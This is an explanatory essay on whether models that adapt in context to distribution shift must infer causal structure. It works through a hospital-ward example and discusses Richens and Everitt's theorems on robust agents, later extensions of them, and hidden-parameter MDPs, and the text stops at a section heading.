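# Does in-context adaptation to distribution shift require models to infer causal structure?

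## What a model could infer when its data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced a machine-learning model's training data and the process that produces the data it meets at test time. The usual guarantees of a model's accuracy assume that these processes are the same, but in practice they differ. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a hospital that trains a pneumonia predictor in August, on X-rays of patients of whom 0.1% have pneumonia. In January the unchanged predictor flags 5% of the week's patients. The patients have changed in some way, and the hospital has to decide whether to trust the predictions.

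Some models adjust to such changes without being retrained or told that anything has changed. A model that does this may need to infer only that the data look different, or it may need to infer which of several familiar situations it is in, exactly what someone altered, or the whole causal structure behind the data. How much it must infer depends a good deal on what it gets to see and on what "must" means.

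### Domains, contexts and causes

A domain, which many papers call an "environment", is one fixed set of conditions under which data arise, such as one hospital in one season. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) count time, location and experimental interventions among the things that distinguish environments. A shift is announced if the model receives a description of the change along with its data, and unannounced if it receives only the data.

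The context is whatever the model has in its current input before it must answer, such as earlier sentences for a language model or earlier patients for a diagnostic one. It is labelled if it includes the right answers and unlabelled otherwise. In-context adaptation is a change in the model's predictions or actions that the context causes while the weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed. (Test-time adaptation is a wider term that includes methods that update the weights.) Theoretical work mostly studies one format, a prompt of labelled pairs followed by a query, all from the same distribution. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) is a typical example. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues argue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) that this format is too narrow, and that any task in which earlier observations reduce later errors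 elicits some kind of in-context learning. Their examples include instructions, time series, and maths problems shown without solutions. This broader sense is the useful one for unannounced shifts, because labels are often missing.

Most language models are transformers, networks in which each token (a word or a piece of one) draws on other tokens through a step called attention. Attention is called "causal" when tokens cannot draw on later ones. The word refers to the order of the tokens, not to cause and effect.

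A is a direct cause of B if forcing A to different values changes the likelihood of B with all else held constant, according to the introductory definition in *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020). A causal graph has one arrow for each such relation. Each variable has a mechanism, which is its probability distribution given its direct causes. An intervention is an outside change to how one or more variables are set that leaves the other mechanisms alone. An arrow means more than a correlation. For example, the number of storks predicts the human birth rate fairly well (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012, *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*), but nobody should expect importing storks to raise the birth rate.

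Many distribution shifts are interventions in this sense. Richens and Everitt (2024) rely on this idea in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, but note that some shifts (a biased selection of cases, or wholly new variables) do not fit it naturally.

There is also an older classification that mentions no arrows. Write X for the input and Y for what the model has to predict. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(X,Y) moves:

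- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same.
- Concept shift, or concept drift: P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same.

A model cannot detect concept shift in this strict sense from an unlabelled context. If a hospital starts grading the same scans by a different rule, the scans look no different.

Schölkopf and colleagues make explicit the assumption that connects the classification to the causal arrows: a mechanism carries no information about the distribution of the causes fed into it. If X causes Y, the mechanism is P(Y|X), and a change in the distribution of X gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y|X), as in covariate shift. If Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X|Y), and P(Y|X) follows by Bayes' rule from that mechanism and the frequency of Y, so it changes whenever that frequency does, as in label shift.

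It can be surprisingly hard to tell whether an image causes its label or the label causes the image. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether a digital edit to the image would have changed the label. If the image is a photograph of a skin lesion and the label is a biopsy result, the edit would not have changed the label, because the disease causes the lesion's appearance. The edit would have changed the label if a doctor had looked at the photograph and labeled the lesion "suspicious".

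### One ward, several right answers

Let Y be a disease and X a symptom. A skin infection and scratching will do nicely, because each can plausibly cause the other. In the ward where the model trained, 10% of patients have the infection, 90% of infected patients scratch, and 20% of the others do. So

P(X=1) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27, and P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3.

The model is now used in a new ward where 55% of patients scratch. It has data on the patients but no test results. What probability of infection should it give a patient who scratches?

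Suppose infection causes scratching, and an outbreak has made infection more common. The share of patients who scratch is still 90% among the infected and 20% among the others. If 55% of all patients now scratch, the new prevalence q satisfies 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.55, which gives q = 0.5. The probability that a scratching patient is infected is then 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82.

Suppose instead that scratching causes infection by breaking the skin, and that a new laundry detergent has made more patients scratch. The detergent doesn't change how scratching leads to infection, so the answer stays at 1/3.

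The unlabelled patient data in the context are identical in the two cases, but the correct answers differ. No matter how much more unlabelled data is added, only an assumption about causes can determine which answer is correct.

Knowing the causal direction is not enough either. Suppose infection still causes scratching, but the detergent has changed and now makes some patients scratch whether or not they are infected. To raise the share of patients who scratch from 27% to 55%, it must affect about 38% of those who would otherwise not scratch. The prevalence of infection remains 10%, and a scratching patient is now infected with probability 0.17.

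| What happened | Infected now | P(infected), scratching | P(infected), not scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection causes scratching; outbreak | 50% | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Scratching causes infection; detergent | 19% | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Infection causes scratching; detergent | 10% | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The outbreak and the last row have the same causal direction but differ in what changed. In the two detergent rows, the same thing changed but the causal direction is different. Schölkopf and colleagues note more generally that even when Y is known to cause X, one must still decide whether P(Y) or P(X|Y) has changed, which requires further assumptions about the form of the mechanism.

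Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the corresponding theorem in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. A method with perfect knowledge of the training distribution and of the new inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new domain if and only if the method's assumptions about the shift single out one P(Y|X) there. In the ward example, calling everybody healthy is the best rule the old numbers support if all mistakes are equally bad. That rule misclassified 10% of patients in the old ward. In the new ward it misclassifies 50%, 19% or 10%, depending on the row, although the inputs look the same in every row.

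One can object to calling the deciding assumption causal. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) argues that questions about interventions need only ordinary probability, and the outbreak assumption can be written as "P(X|Y) is the same in both wards" without drawing an arrow. But the arrow gives a reason to believe that assumption rather than its rival. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that both assumptions can hold at once when the input determines the label with certainty. When we do have to choose between the rows, it is fair to call the assumption we use causal, as long as nobody takes this to mean that the model must store a graph.

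Labels remove the difficulty. Suppose test results come back for twenty scratching patients in the new ward. About sixteen will be infected in the outbreak, seven if scratching causes infection, and three in the last row. Counting the infected patients gives the answer, and would do so even if prevalence and mechanism had both changed at once. This is refitting, which means estimating a new predictor from labelled examples of the new domain without using causal structure. A context that mixes labelled and unlabelled examples may need fewer labels. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers*, prove that a transformer prompted to work in steps can predict better by combining a few labelled examples with a block of unlabelled ones, though in their setting all the examples belong to one task.

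The labels have to come from the new ward. TabPFN is a transformer that takes a whole labelled table as its context and predicts the labels of further rows. *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment* reports that TabPFN performs poorly under label shift and is often biased towards the majority class in its context. A context full of patients from the old ward therefore pulls the predictions back towards the old prevalence.

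### Four things to infer

A model in the new ward might infer that something has changed, which domain it is in, which variable the intervention acted on, or what the causal graph is. These inferences make quite different behaviour possible, though all four could loosely be described as "the model understood the shift".

A model can easily detect that something has changed, at least when the distribution of its inputs shifts. If 55 of the first 100 patients scratch when 27 would be usual, the difference is more than six standard errors. Detecting the change doesn't yet give the model a better prediction, but it can lower its confidence, request test results or hand the case over to a person.

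Telling a harmful change from a harmless one is harder. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm for TabPFN and its relative TabICL. It briefly retrains the model's output stage to contradict the model's own predictions on the new batch while still predicting some labelled old cases correctly. These aims conflict when the new batch resembles the old data but barely interfere when it doesn't, so an unusually low error on the old cases triggers the alarm. Across 14 datasets, it matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful shifts. But the accompanying theorem covers only extreme shifts (its condition failed on all ten benchmarks where it was estimated), and no alarm could tell the rows of the ward table apart without labels for the new batch, because the batches are the same. The alarm also doesn't adapt the model to the shift. Nguyen and colleagues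 tested a version of TabPFN designed to adjust to drift, and the shift remained harmful on every dataset where it had been harmful.

A model that recognises the domain can switch to a predictor suited to it. Suppose training covered many wards, and every ward where about half the patients scratched had an outbreak. A model can then learn to predict 0.82 whenever about half the patients scratch, without learning what causes what, because the training wards supply the missing assumption. This works only while the regularity holds. In a ward with the new detergent, the model still predicts 0.82, but the true value is 0.33 or 0.17. If half of the training wards like this one had an outbreak and half had the detergent with scratching as the cause, the Bayes-optimal predictor (the one with the lowest expected loss over that known mix of wards) would give 0.58, which is wrong for both kinds of ward.

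If a model knows which variable the intervention changed and which way the causal arrow points, it can re-estimate one mechanism and reuse the rest, sometimes without labels. The outbreak calculation above is a simple case of a method from Lipton and colleagues, which uses the output of any existing classifier in place of the symptom. They measure how often each true class produces each output on old data, count the outputs on new data, and solve linear equations for the new prevalences. The equations have a unique solution only if the classes produce sufficiently different outputs. If infected and healthy patients scratched equally often, for example, we could not estimate prevalence from the 55% figure.

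Other methods try to identify which mechanism changed. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) splits the joint distribution into one mechanism per variable and divides the change among them, but it needs the causal graph as input. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) notes that even full knowledge of the distribution before and after may not identify the intervention, since two different interventions can have the same result. For example, swapping heads and tails on a fair coin gives the same distribution as leaving the coin alone.

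A model needs the causal graph and the mechanisms to predict the effects of interventions that appear nowhere in its data. If every patient in the old ward wore mittens, nobody would scratch. The infection rate would then stay at 10% if infection causes scratching, but fall to 1.4% if scratching causes infection. No number of records from the old ward could show which is true, because with two variables and no further assumptions, either causal direction fits any joint distribution. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor in this position who is transferred to a ward where patients have had a treatment with known effects and side effects, and who cannot experiment. They prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under each of a large set of announced shifts must have learned an approximate causal model.

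A model need not infer these four in order. It can recognise a domain without inferring a causal graph. Conversely, Richens and Everitt observe that unlabelled inputs can in principle reveal a causal arrow if the target of the intervention is known. If the model is told that something outside the ward acted on infection, it can infer from the rise in scratching that infection causes scratching, since scratching would otherwise have stayed at 27%.

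### Three readings of "require"

The claim that adaptation requires causal structure might mean that every low-regret method needs it, whatever the method's design or training. (Regret is how much worse a method does than the best possible one in the same domain.) Richens and Everitt's theorem has this form. A single method that adapts well without causal structure would refute such a claim for the setting in which it works. For unannounced shifts, the obvious candidate is refitting on labelled cases.

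A weaker claim is that no method can adapt without inferring causal structure when its data are limited, for instance to an unlabelled context or a handful of examples. The ward is such a case, and counting test results is not a counterexample because the claim excludes them. Garg and colleagues' theorem requires some restriction that singles out P(Y|X) in the new domain. A causal graph plus the target of the intervention is enough, but so is a reliable association between scratching rates and outbreaks across the training wards. So even with unlabelled data, the need for some assumption does not by itself show that the model must have the causal graph.

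The claim might instead be that trained models actually infer causal structure. This is an empirical question about particular networks, which proofs about all possible methods do little to answer. A network may represent a causal graph that it could adapt without, for instance because the graph lets it adapt from fewer examples, or it may fail to use a graph that it needs.

Training on causal data does not answer the empirical question either. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024), the drift-adjusting version that Nguyen and colleagues tried, was trained on millions of synthetic datasets generated by causal models whose causal links change in strength or form over time. Networks of this kind approximate an average of predictions over all the processes that could have produced their context, and they can do this accurately without identifying any one causal graph.

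A model may also fail to use a causal relation it has learned. In *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), data from interventions were enough to teach a language model causal direction, but passively observed records in the context suppressed this ability. It returned immediately when the experimenters erased those records, without any change to the model's weights.

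## A theorem for agents that are told what changed

Richens and Everitt prove their theorem for agents that receive a full description of each shift and must then act well in the new domain without practicing there. Their proof includes a procedure that an outside observer can use to work out the causal graph from the agent's choices alone.

### The task

Richens and Everitt describe the agent's situation with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with two special nodes, one for the agent's decision and one for utility, the quantity the agent tries to maximise. The other nodes are chance variables. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes before it acts, and arrows into utility show what utility depends on. In a classification task, for example, the agent observes the features and chooses a label, and utility is the negative of the loss. The chance variables must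 include every common cause of any two of them, though the agent may observe only a few or none.

The theorem applies only to tasks that meet two assumptions. First, the decision must not affect any chance variable that in turn affects utility. Driving a car violates this assumption, but forecasting the weather satisfies it because the forecast doesn't change the weather. Second, the best policy must depend on the distribution of the chance variables. If carrying an umbrella were best in every climate, an agent could carry one without knowing anything about rain.

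The shifts are local interventions, which replace each value v of a variable with f(v), where f depends only on v. A local intervention can fix a variable at one value, move an object two metres to the left, or swap true and false. A more general intervention could make Y respond to X. If Y already causes X, that would create a cycle and have to be excluded, so a list of the permitted interventions would reveal part of the graph that the proof has to recover.

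One can also mix local interventions, applying one with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Adding random noise to a sensor is one such mixture. Mixing interventions that fix every chance variable can produce any joint distribution.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns an agent with an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions. For almost all tasks that meet the two assumptions, its policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that affect utility, directly or indirectly. These variables include those that affect utility only by influencing what the agent observes.

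"Almost all" here means that if someone drew the task's probabilities and payoffs from any smooth distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. The exceptions are finely tuned. In one that Richens and Everitt give, a variable changes only the spread of another variable, not its average, and only the average affects expected utility.

Theorem 2 relaxes optimality and requires only that the agent's regret be at most δ in every shifted domain. The agent's policies then determine an approximate causal model, and for small δ the worst error in the model's probabilities grows linearly with δ. The recovered graph may lack arrows for weak effects, but every arrow in it is also in the true graph.

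Theorem 3 proves the converse, that anyone with the true causal model can compute an optimal policy for any described intervention, local or not, and for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. If each probability in the model is off by at most a small ε, the regret grows linearly with ε. The result for an exact model was already well known. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* applies the same idea to tasks with many steps and partly hidden states. Its planner starts from a causal model and maintains a joint belief about the current state and domain, so it can plan even when the domain is unknown. Over a finite number of steps, the value of the best plan remains a piecewise linear and convex function of this belief, so a standard family of planning methods still works.

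### Reading probabilities off an agent's bets

A small example shows how an agent's choices can reveal a causal graph. A switch has a faulty connection to a lamp. When the switch is down, the lamp is off 70% of the time, and when the switch is up, it is off 10% of the time. The percentages come from an abstract example in Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. An agent that can see neither the switch nor the lamp bets on whether the lamp is on, winning 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. An experimenter who doesn't know the percentages, or even whether the switch affects the lamp, can describe interventions to the agent and watch how it bets.

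The experimenter first announces that the switch will be down. The agent bets on "off", which reveals only that "off" has a probability above one half. To get the number itself, the experimenter announces a mixture: with probability q the switch will be down, and with probability 1 − q a lamp that always burns will replace the faulty one. Write p for the unknown probability that the lamp is off when someone forces the switch down. Under the mixture the lamp is off with probability pq, so an optimal agent bets on "off" when pq exceeds 1/2 and on "on" when it is smaller. Since p is really 0.7, the agent changes its bet at q = 5/7. The experimenter sees the change there and solves

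p × 5/7 = 1/2, which gives p = 0.7.

With the switch up, the agent bets on "on", so the experimenter now mixes in a lamp that never lights. The bet changes at q = 5/9, which gives a probability of 0.9 for "on" and 0.1 for "off". Forcing the switch to different positions changes the lamp's behaviour, so the switch is a cause of the lamp. The graph has no cycles, so the lamp can't also be a cause of the switch.

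The experimenter can also find out how often the switch is down when nobody interferes with it. Suppose that leaving the switch alone and repeating the procedure gives a probability of 0.4 that the lamp is off. If the switch is down a fraction b of the time, then 0.7b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.4, so b is one half. The general proof works the same way, starting with the variables that directly affect utility and moving back one cause at a time, using the probabilities it has already found. At each step, the interventions fix all the variables that are not on the path to utility. Changing one of these while keeping the others fixed shows whether it is a direct cause of the variable in question.

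An imperfect agent makes the experimenter's estimate of p less precise. With regret of up to 0.1, the agent may make the wrong bet whenever the two bets' chances of winning differ by no more than 0.1. It could therefore change its bet anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79, and the estimate of p could be anything from 0.64 to 0.78. With regret of at most 0.01, the estimate would lie between 0.69 and 0.71. If the switch only changed the lamp's chance of being off from 70% to 68%, the experimenter could easily miss the effect when using the agent with the larger regret bound, and would then have to leave the arrow out.

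But the linear growth in Theorem 2 can be steep. To find b, the experimenter divides by 0.7 − 0.1, so an error of 0.01 in the 0.4 becomes an error of 0.017 in b. If the lamp were off 42% of the time with the switch down and 40% with it up, the same error would become 0.5, making the estimate useless. When a cause affects utility through several weak links, the experimenter can learn much about it from the agent's choices only if the regret is tiny.

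*proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model* argues that Theorem 2 also needs three assumptions that Richens and Everitt don't state: the imperfect agent does not randomise, its regret is small for each observation separately, and it changes its action at points slightly displaced from the optimal ones. The second is stronger than assuming low average regret, since an agent with low average regret can still do terribly after a rare observation. The third matters less, at least when there are two actions and the agent does not randomise. Richens and Everitt estimate where the agent changes its action by drawing q at random many times and counting how often each action appears. The regret bound determines the action outside the blurred range, so with enough draws the estimate falls within that range, however erratically the agent behaves inside it.

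Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden binary variables, an arrow between them in a random direction, a random joint distribution and a random utility function, and the agent chose between two actions. They varied how much regret the agent was allowed, measured as a fraction of the gap in expected utility between the two actions before any shift. When the allowed regret was 30% of that gap, the procedure still recovered the correct graph in about 90% of the environments, compared with half for guessing. The error rate also seemed to grow more slowly than the regret.

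This experiment tested the recovery procedure, not a trained network. The simulated agent calculated the best action from the true environment, but chose at random whenever the worse action fell within the regret bound. The agent therefore had the causal information from the start, and the experiment measured how much of it the procedure could recover despite the random choices.

### How strong the premises are

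The agent in the lamp game sees nothing, but it adjusts its bets to every change to the switch and the lamp because the experimenter tells it about them. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* compares this to a sense organ that sits outside the causal graph of the world. A real agent has to notice a change through its ordinary observations, which the same change may have distorted. Richens and Everitt assume the agent is told about changes because that case is easier, and they add in a footnote that the theorem also covers agents that can adapt without being told.

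The range of shifts is a more serious matter, because the agent must do well under every mixture of local interventions on every chance variable, including variables it never observes. An agent might bet optimally on the lamp however often the switch is down, but never have had to deal with a replaced lamp. It should bet on "off" when the switch is down more than two thirds of the time. The threshold would be the same in a house where the lamp was off 60% of the time with the switch down and 30% with it up. An agent that knows only this threshold adapts perfectly to any change in how often the switch is down, in both houses, without knowing how strongly the switch affects the lamp in either.

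Richens and Everitt acknowledge that agents robust to fewer shifts should reveal less of the causal model, but their theorems don't quantify how much less. This leaves most practical cases open, because an engineer usually cares about a few likely shifts, and one threshold is enough for some sets of shifts.

The proof also relies on blinding the agent, which means hiding some of its observations without changing anything else. Richens and Everitt count this as a local intervention. *An Illustrated Summary* objects that it changes the graph, because fixing an observed variable at a constant value would hide it from the agent but would also disturb everything else the variable affects. The objection seems right, but it implies only that the agent must cope with one more kind of change.

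The phrase "has learned a causal model" is the part of the premise most likely to mislead. Richens and Everitt mean that the agent's policy is informationally equivalent to the model, so anyone who has the policy for every shift can calculate the graph and its probabilities. The agent need not contain anything that looks like a graph. A list reading "change at 5/7 with the switch down, at 5/9 with it up" holds the same information as the two percentages, and an agent could bet perfectly by consulting it. *An Illustrated Summary* draws a parallel with the theorem that consistent preferences among gambles imply a utility function. One can construct the function from a person's choices, but the person may not have it in mind or calculate with it.

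The outsider must give the recovery procedure the utility function and a list of the chance variables, and a different list would produce a different graph from the same agent. *An Illustrated Summary* therefore describes the procedure as extracting the causal beliefs implied by the agent's behaviour, expressed in the variables the outsider has chosen. A network can fully satisfy the theorem even if a search of its activations finds no causal graph.

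The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent. If the training data do not determine the causal model, no architecture can achieve low regret under all these shifts.

### Two older theorems

People often cite the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) as proof that any good controller of a system must be a model of it. Richens and Everitt reply that the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. That function could be constant, so a heater stuck at one setting would count as a model of the house. Their own theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the best policy varies with the distribution.

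The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that passively observed data almost never determine the answers to all questions about interventions. The theorem alone doesn't show that adaptation requires causal knowledge, because an agent only has to choose good actions. That might require far less than answering every question about interventions, and the agent may draw on experiments or on useful assumptions that have nothing to do with causes. Richens and Everitt supply the missing step for their class of shifts by showing that choosing optimally under all of them is enough to determine the answer to every question about interventions on the variables that affect utility.

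Together, the two results imply that an agent can't generally learn to adapt this broadly from passive records alone, because doing so would require the records to determine the causal model. The agent needs interventional data, or further assumptions that let it identify the model.

Richens and Everitt also explain why earlier work on transportability theory didn't settle the question. The theory describes when a result from one domain carries over to another, given partial knowledge of the causal graph. It treats causal assumptions as the only ones available, but deep learning relies on many others. Using the theory to conclude that a network must have causal knowledge would therefore be what they call "proof by assumption".

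### When the agent's actions change the world

Most decisions affect the world, but the original theorems assume that they don't. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, criticizes this assumption for confining the theorems to "a very limited set of decision tasks". Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop it, because they thought it mainly simplified the proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, drop it and recover causal models from optimal agents whose actions influence their environment. One of their examples is a factory robot that moves around and transforms the objects it works on.

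The outsider needs some causal knowledge beforehand. In the earlier workshop version, Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the outsider already knows which variables the decision affects directly, what else affects those variables, and the exact probabilities with which they respond. The procedure then recovers the rest of the model. In one of their examples, a controller observes the month and decides whether to run a lawn sprinkler. To learn about this garden from the controller's choices, the outsider would already need to know how the sprinkler and the rain together affect the wetness of the grass.

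An example shows that the theorem needs this assumption. Suppose the controller receives 1 if the lawn is wet and pays 0.3 for the water if it runs the sprinkler. The sprinkler raises the chance of wet grass from 20% to 70% on one lawn and from 40% to 90% on another. The expected gain is 0.5 on both, which exceeds the cost, so the controller should run the sprinkler on both. A local intervention on the wetness, such as covering the lawn or swapping wet and dry, changes the gain equally on both lawns, so the same policy is optimal for both under every such shift. The controller has to know the gain, but it can adapt perfectly without knowing how often the grass is wet when the sprinkler is off, and nobody can infer that rate from its choices. Richens and Everitt were therefore a little too optimistic, because even perfect adaptation can leave part of the causal model undetermined when actions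 have effects.

The workshop version also excludes this sprinkler because its procedure requires that no action be best for every fixed setting of the variables that utility depends on. If the wetness of the lawn is fixed, leaving the sprinkler off is always best because it saves water. Similarly, if an action directly lowers utility and helps only through its effects, not taking it is always best when those effects are fixed. Such actions must make up a large share of what people and robots do.

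Under the method's assumptions, if several agents share an environment, one perfectly adaptable agent can be enough to recover the whole model, provided the others stick to fixed policies. The experimenter can then compute optimal policies for the others. Ceriscioli and Mohan also extend the method to tasks that unfold over time by treating two successive time steps as a single diagram. This works if the mechanisms stay the same from step to step, but can mislead if they change. For example, if irrigation moistens a farm's soil in the dry season but makes no difference to ground that rain has already soaked, two days from the rainy season would wrongly suggest that irrigation never matters.

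The procedure's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, so it is more useful for proving that the information is there than for examining large systems. The workshop version covers only optimal agents, and Ceriscioli lists the causal beliefs of suboptimal agents among the open problems.

### New goals require less than new domains

An agent can also be flexible by pursuing new goals in a world that stays the same. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what this requires. They consider a fully observed environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where every state can be reached from every other. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach this state, then take that action there", or a set of such sequences, any one of which satisfies the goal. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.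 For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

They prove that the policy of such an agent determines the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the probability P of each next state given the current state and action. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with P = 0.5, an agent that achieves goals of depth 51 as well as possible reveals the probability to within 0.1. An agent with half that success rate reveals it to within about 0.14. The proof again relies on forced choices, with either-or goals in place of the mixtures used for the lamp. The agent's first action shows which alternative has the better chance of success, and a series of such choices gives an estimate of the probability.

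Depth is essential, because an agent that is optimal for single-step goals need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly as one over the square root of the depth the agent could handle. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

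Transition probabilities leave out part of the causal structure, though. Take a greenhouse whose state is its temperature and a thermometer reading. An agent that knows how likely each combination is to follow each heater setting can plan for any goal defined on the two, such as a reading of 20 degrees followed by one of 25. But almost any such set of probabilities is consistent both with the temperature causing the reading at the same moment and with the reading causing the temperature. If someone announces that the thermometer will be jammed at 30 degrees, the agent can't work out from these probabilities alone whether the plants will get hot.

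Richens and colleagues conclude that generalising to new domains takes strictly more knowledge of the environment than generalising to new goals. The original theorems are consistent with this. By Theorem 3, an agent with the full causal model can generalise to any new goal defined on the same variables, but mastering every goal in the greenhouse does not determine the causal arrow between temperature and thermometer. An agent that masters those goals still has some causal knowledge, since it can predict what its own actions will do. Richens and colleagues leave to future work exactly how much causal structure follows from competence at many goals, and what an agent would have to learn about variables it cannot see.

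## What memory must hold when the agent is not told

Richens and Everitt's theorem is about agents that receive a description of each shift, but they argue that it also covers agents that don't. Adapting to a known shift is "strictly easier" than adapting to an unknown one, they write, so the harder task requires at least the same knowledge. They explain in a footnote that an agent that does well in every domain without a description of the shift would do just as well with one, since it could ignore the description. It would then have low regret under announced shifts, and the theorem would apply.

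### From announced shifts to unannounced ones

This argument relies on three premises. First, some agent must have low regret in every domain without being given a description of the domain. Second, giving that agent a description it ignores must make it the kind of agent the theorem covers. Third, if the agent's policies across all the domains together determine a causal model, the agent must have learned that model.

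No such agent exists if it has to act before it has seen anything of the new domain. In the lamp game, the agent bets on whether a lamp it can't see is on, and wins 1 if it is right. Suppose somebody has fitted a lamp that is always on in one domain and a lamp that is always off in another. An agent that doesn't know which domain it is in has to bet the same way in both. If it bets "on" with probability r, its regret is 1 − r in the first domain and r in the second, so its regret is at least one half in one of them. The footnote is still true of agents that have to act this early, but only because none of them meets its condition.

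If the agent sees how the lamp behaved on 100 earlier occasions in the same domain and bets on whichever outcome was more common, its expected regret is below 0.02 in every domain, whatever anyone has done to the switch or the lamp. This is the simplest form of refitting. But its rule doesn't involve the switch, and would work equally well in a house where the switch isn't connected to anything.

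The recovery procedure cannot rely on announcing that the switch will be down, because this agent ignores announcements. Instead, the experimenter has to hold the switch down, record 100 outcomes and show them to the agent. The experimenter can then infer from the agent's bets, as before, that the lamp is off about 70% of the time when the switch is down. But the experimenter could have learned this without the agent by counting the outcomes, because the causal information came from the experiments.

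So the theorem doesn't cover a refitting agent that ignores descriptions, because the theorem's agent chooses its bet from a description of an intervention. The refitting agent instead bets based on the outcomes the house produces when it applies the intervention. One could convert it into the theorem's agent by adding a device that works out from a description what outcomes the house would produce, but that device would be a causal model.

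The footnote also mentions agents that infer the shift and then act on that inference. The theorem does apply to an agent that works out from its context that the switch is down and then bets as it would have if told. But the refitting agent infers only how often the lamp is on.

Adapting with a description of the shift is strictly easier than adapting without one when both agents have the same data. Here the agent with the description sees no outcomes from the new domain, and the agent without it does, so neither task is easier in general. Richens and Everitt exclude the second case. They count retraining in the new domain as a form of adaptation but study only agents that adapt without it. In-context learning is hard to classify this way, because a model can learn from the outcomes in its context while its weights stay fixed.

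Their discussion of transfer learning is more careful than the footnote. A learner's policy for a target domain is a function of its source data and any data it gets from that domain. If the learner has low regret in every target domain, the causal model must therefore be identifiable from the source data and the data from all the target domains together. The refitting agent satisfies this trivially, because its data from all the target domains amount to a complete set of experiments. But in any one domain it has only that domain's data, which may not be enough to identify any arrow in the causal graph.

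The condition is harder to meet when the target data are poor. If the learner gets no data from the new domains, it has to infer the causal arrows from the source data, which is impossible for two variables without further assumptions. The argument from known to unknown shifts therefore works best for agents that have little information, and fails for agents that see enough outcomes.

### Hidden parameters

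An agent that isn't told about a shift must get the relevant information elsewhere, usually from memory. In a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the agent sees the current state, and the next state depends only on that state and the agent's action. In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only part of the state, so its earlier observations can help it act. An unannounced shift turns a Markov decision process into a POMDP in which the domain is the hidden part of the state.

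Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, describe a useful special case. An agent that swings a series of bats will find that they differ in weight and length. It doesn't have to learn to swing from scratch each time, because a few numbers fully specify how each bat behaves. The agent keeps a belief about these numbers, meaning a probability distribution over their possible values, and updates it as it swings. The hidden numbers stay fixed during a task, and the agent knows when it has been handed a new bat. It therefore has to infer which bat it has, but not that the bat has changed. (Tracking changes that come without warning is a harder problem.)

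One of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris's experiments shows that an agent can infer more than it needs. In the cartpole task, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. They varied the pole's mass and length, trained their model on seven combinations, and gave it 50 data points from each combination they tested it on. Its squared error in predicting changes in the pole's angular velocity was about a sixth of that of a model that pooled the same data without distinguishing between poles. But the agent didn't need to know how the poles differed, because the best policy is the same for all of them: if the pole is falling to the left, move the cart left.

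Later versions allow richer hidden parameters. *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Killian, 2017) uses a neural network in which the parameters can interact nonlinearly with the state. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (Perez, Such and Karaletsos, 2020) lets rewards vary as well as dynamics. Its agent infers the hidden variables at test time and adapts within a single episode to new combinations of dynamics and rewards. One variant builds some causal structure into the model by hand, with separate hidden variables for the agent's body, its surroundings and its goal to match the separate causes of variation. In the basic version, the parameters need only predict what happens next, and need not correspond to recognisable physical quantities such as mass or length.

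An agent can also know everything relevant about its present domain without knowing which intervention produced it. In an example from *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, a fair coin comes up heads three quarters of the time after some alteration. A device might be turning over either half of the tails, or all of the tails and half of the heads, and an agent betting on this coin doesn't need to know which. The difference would matter if a coin with 90% heads were put into the same device, because the result would be 95% heads in the first case and 55% in the second.

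### When two domains call for different actions

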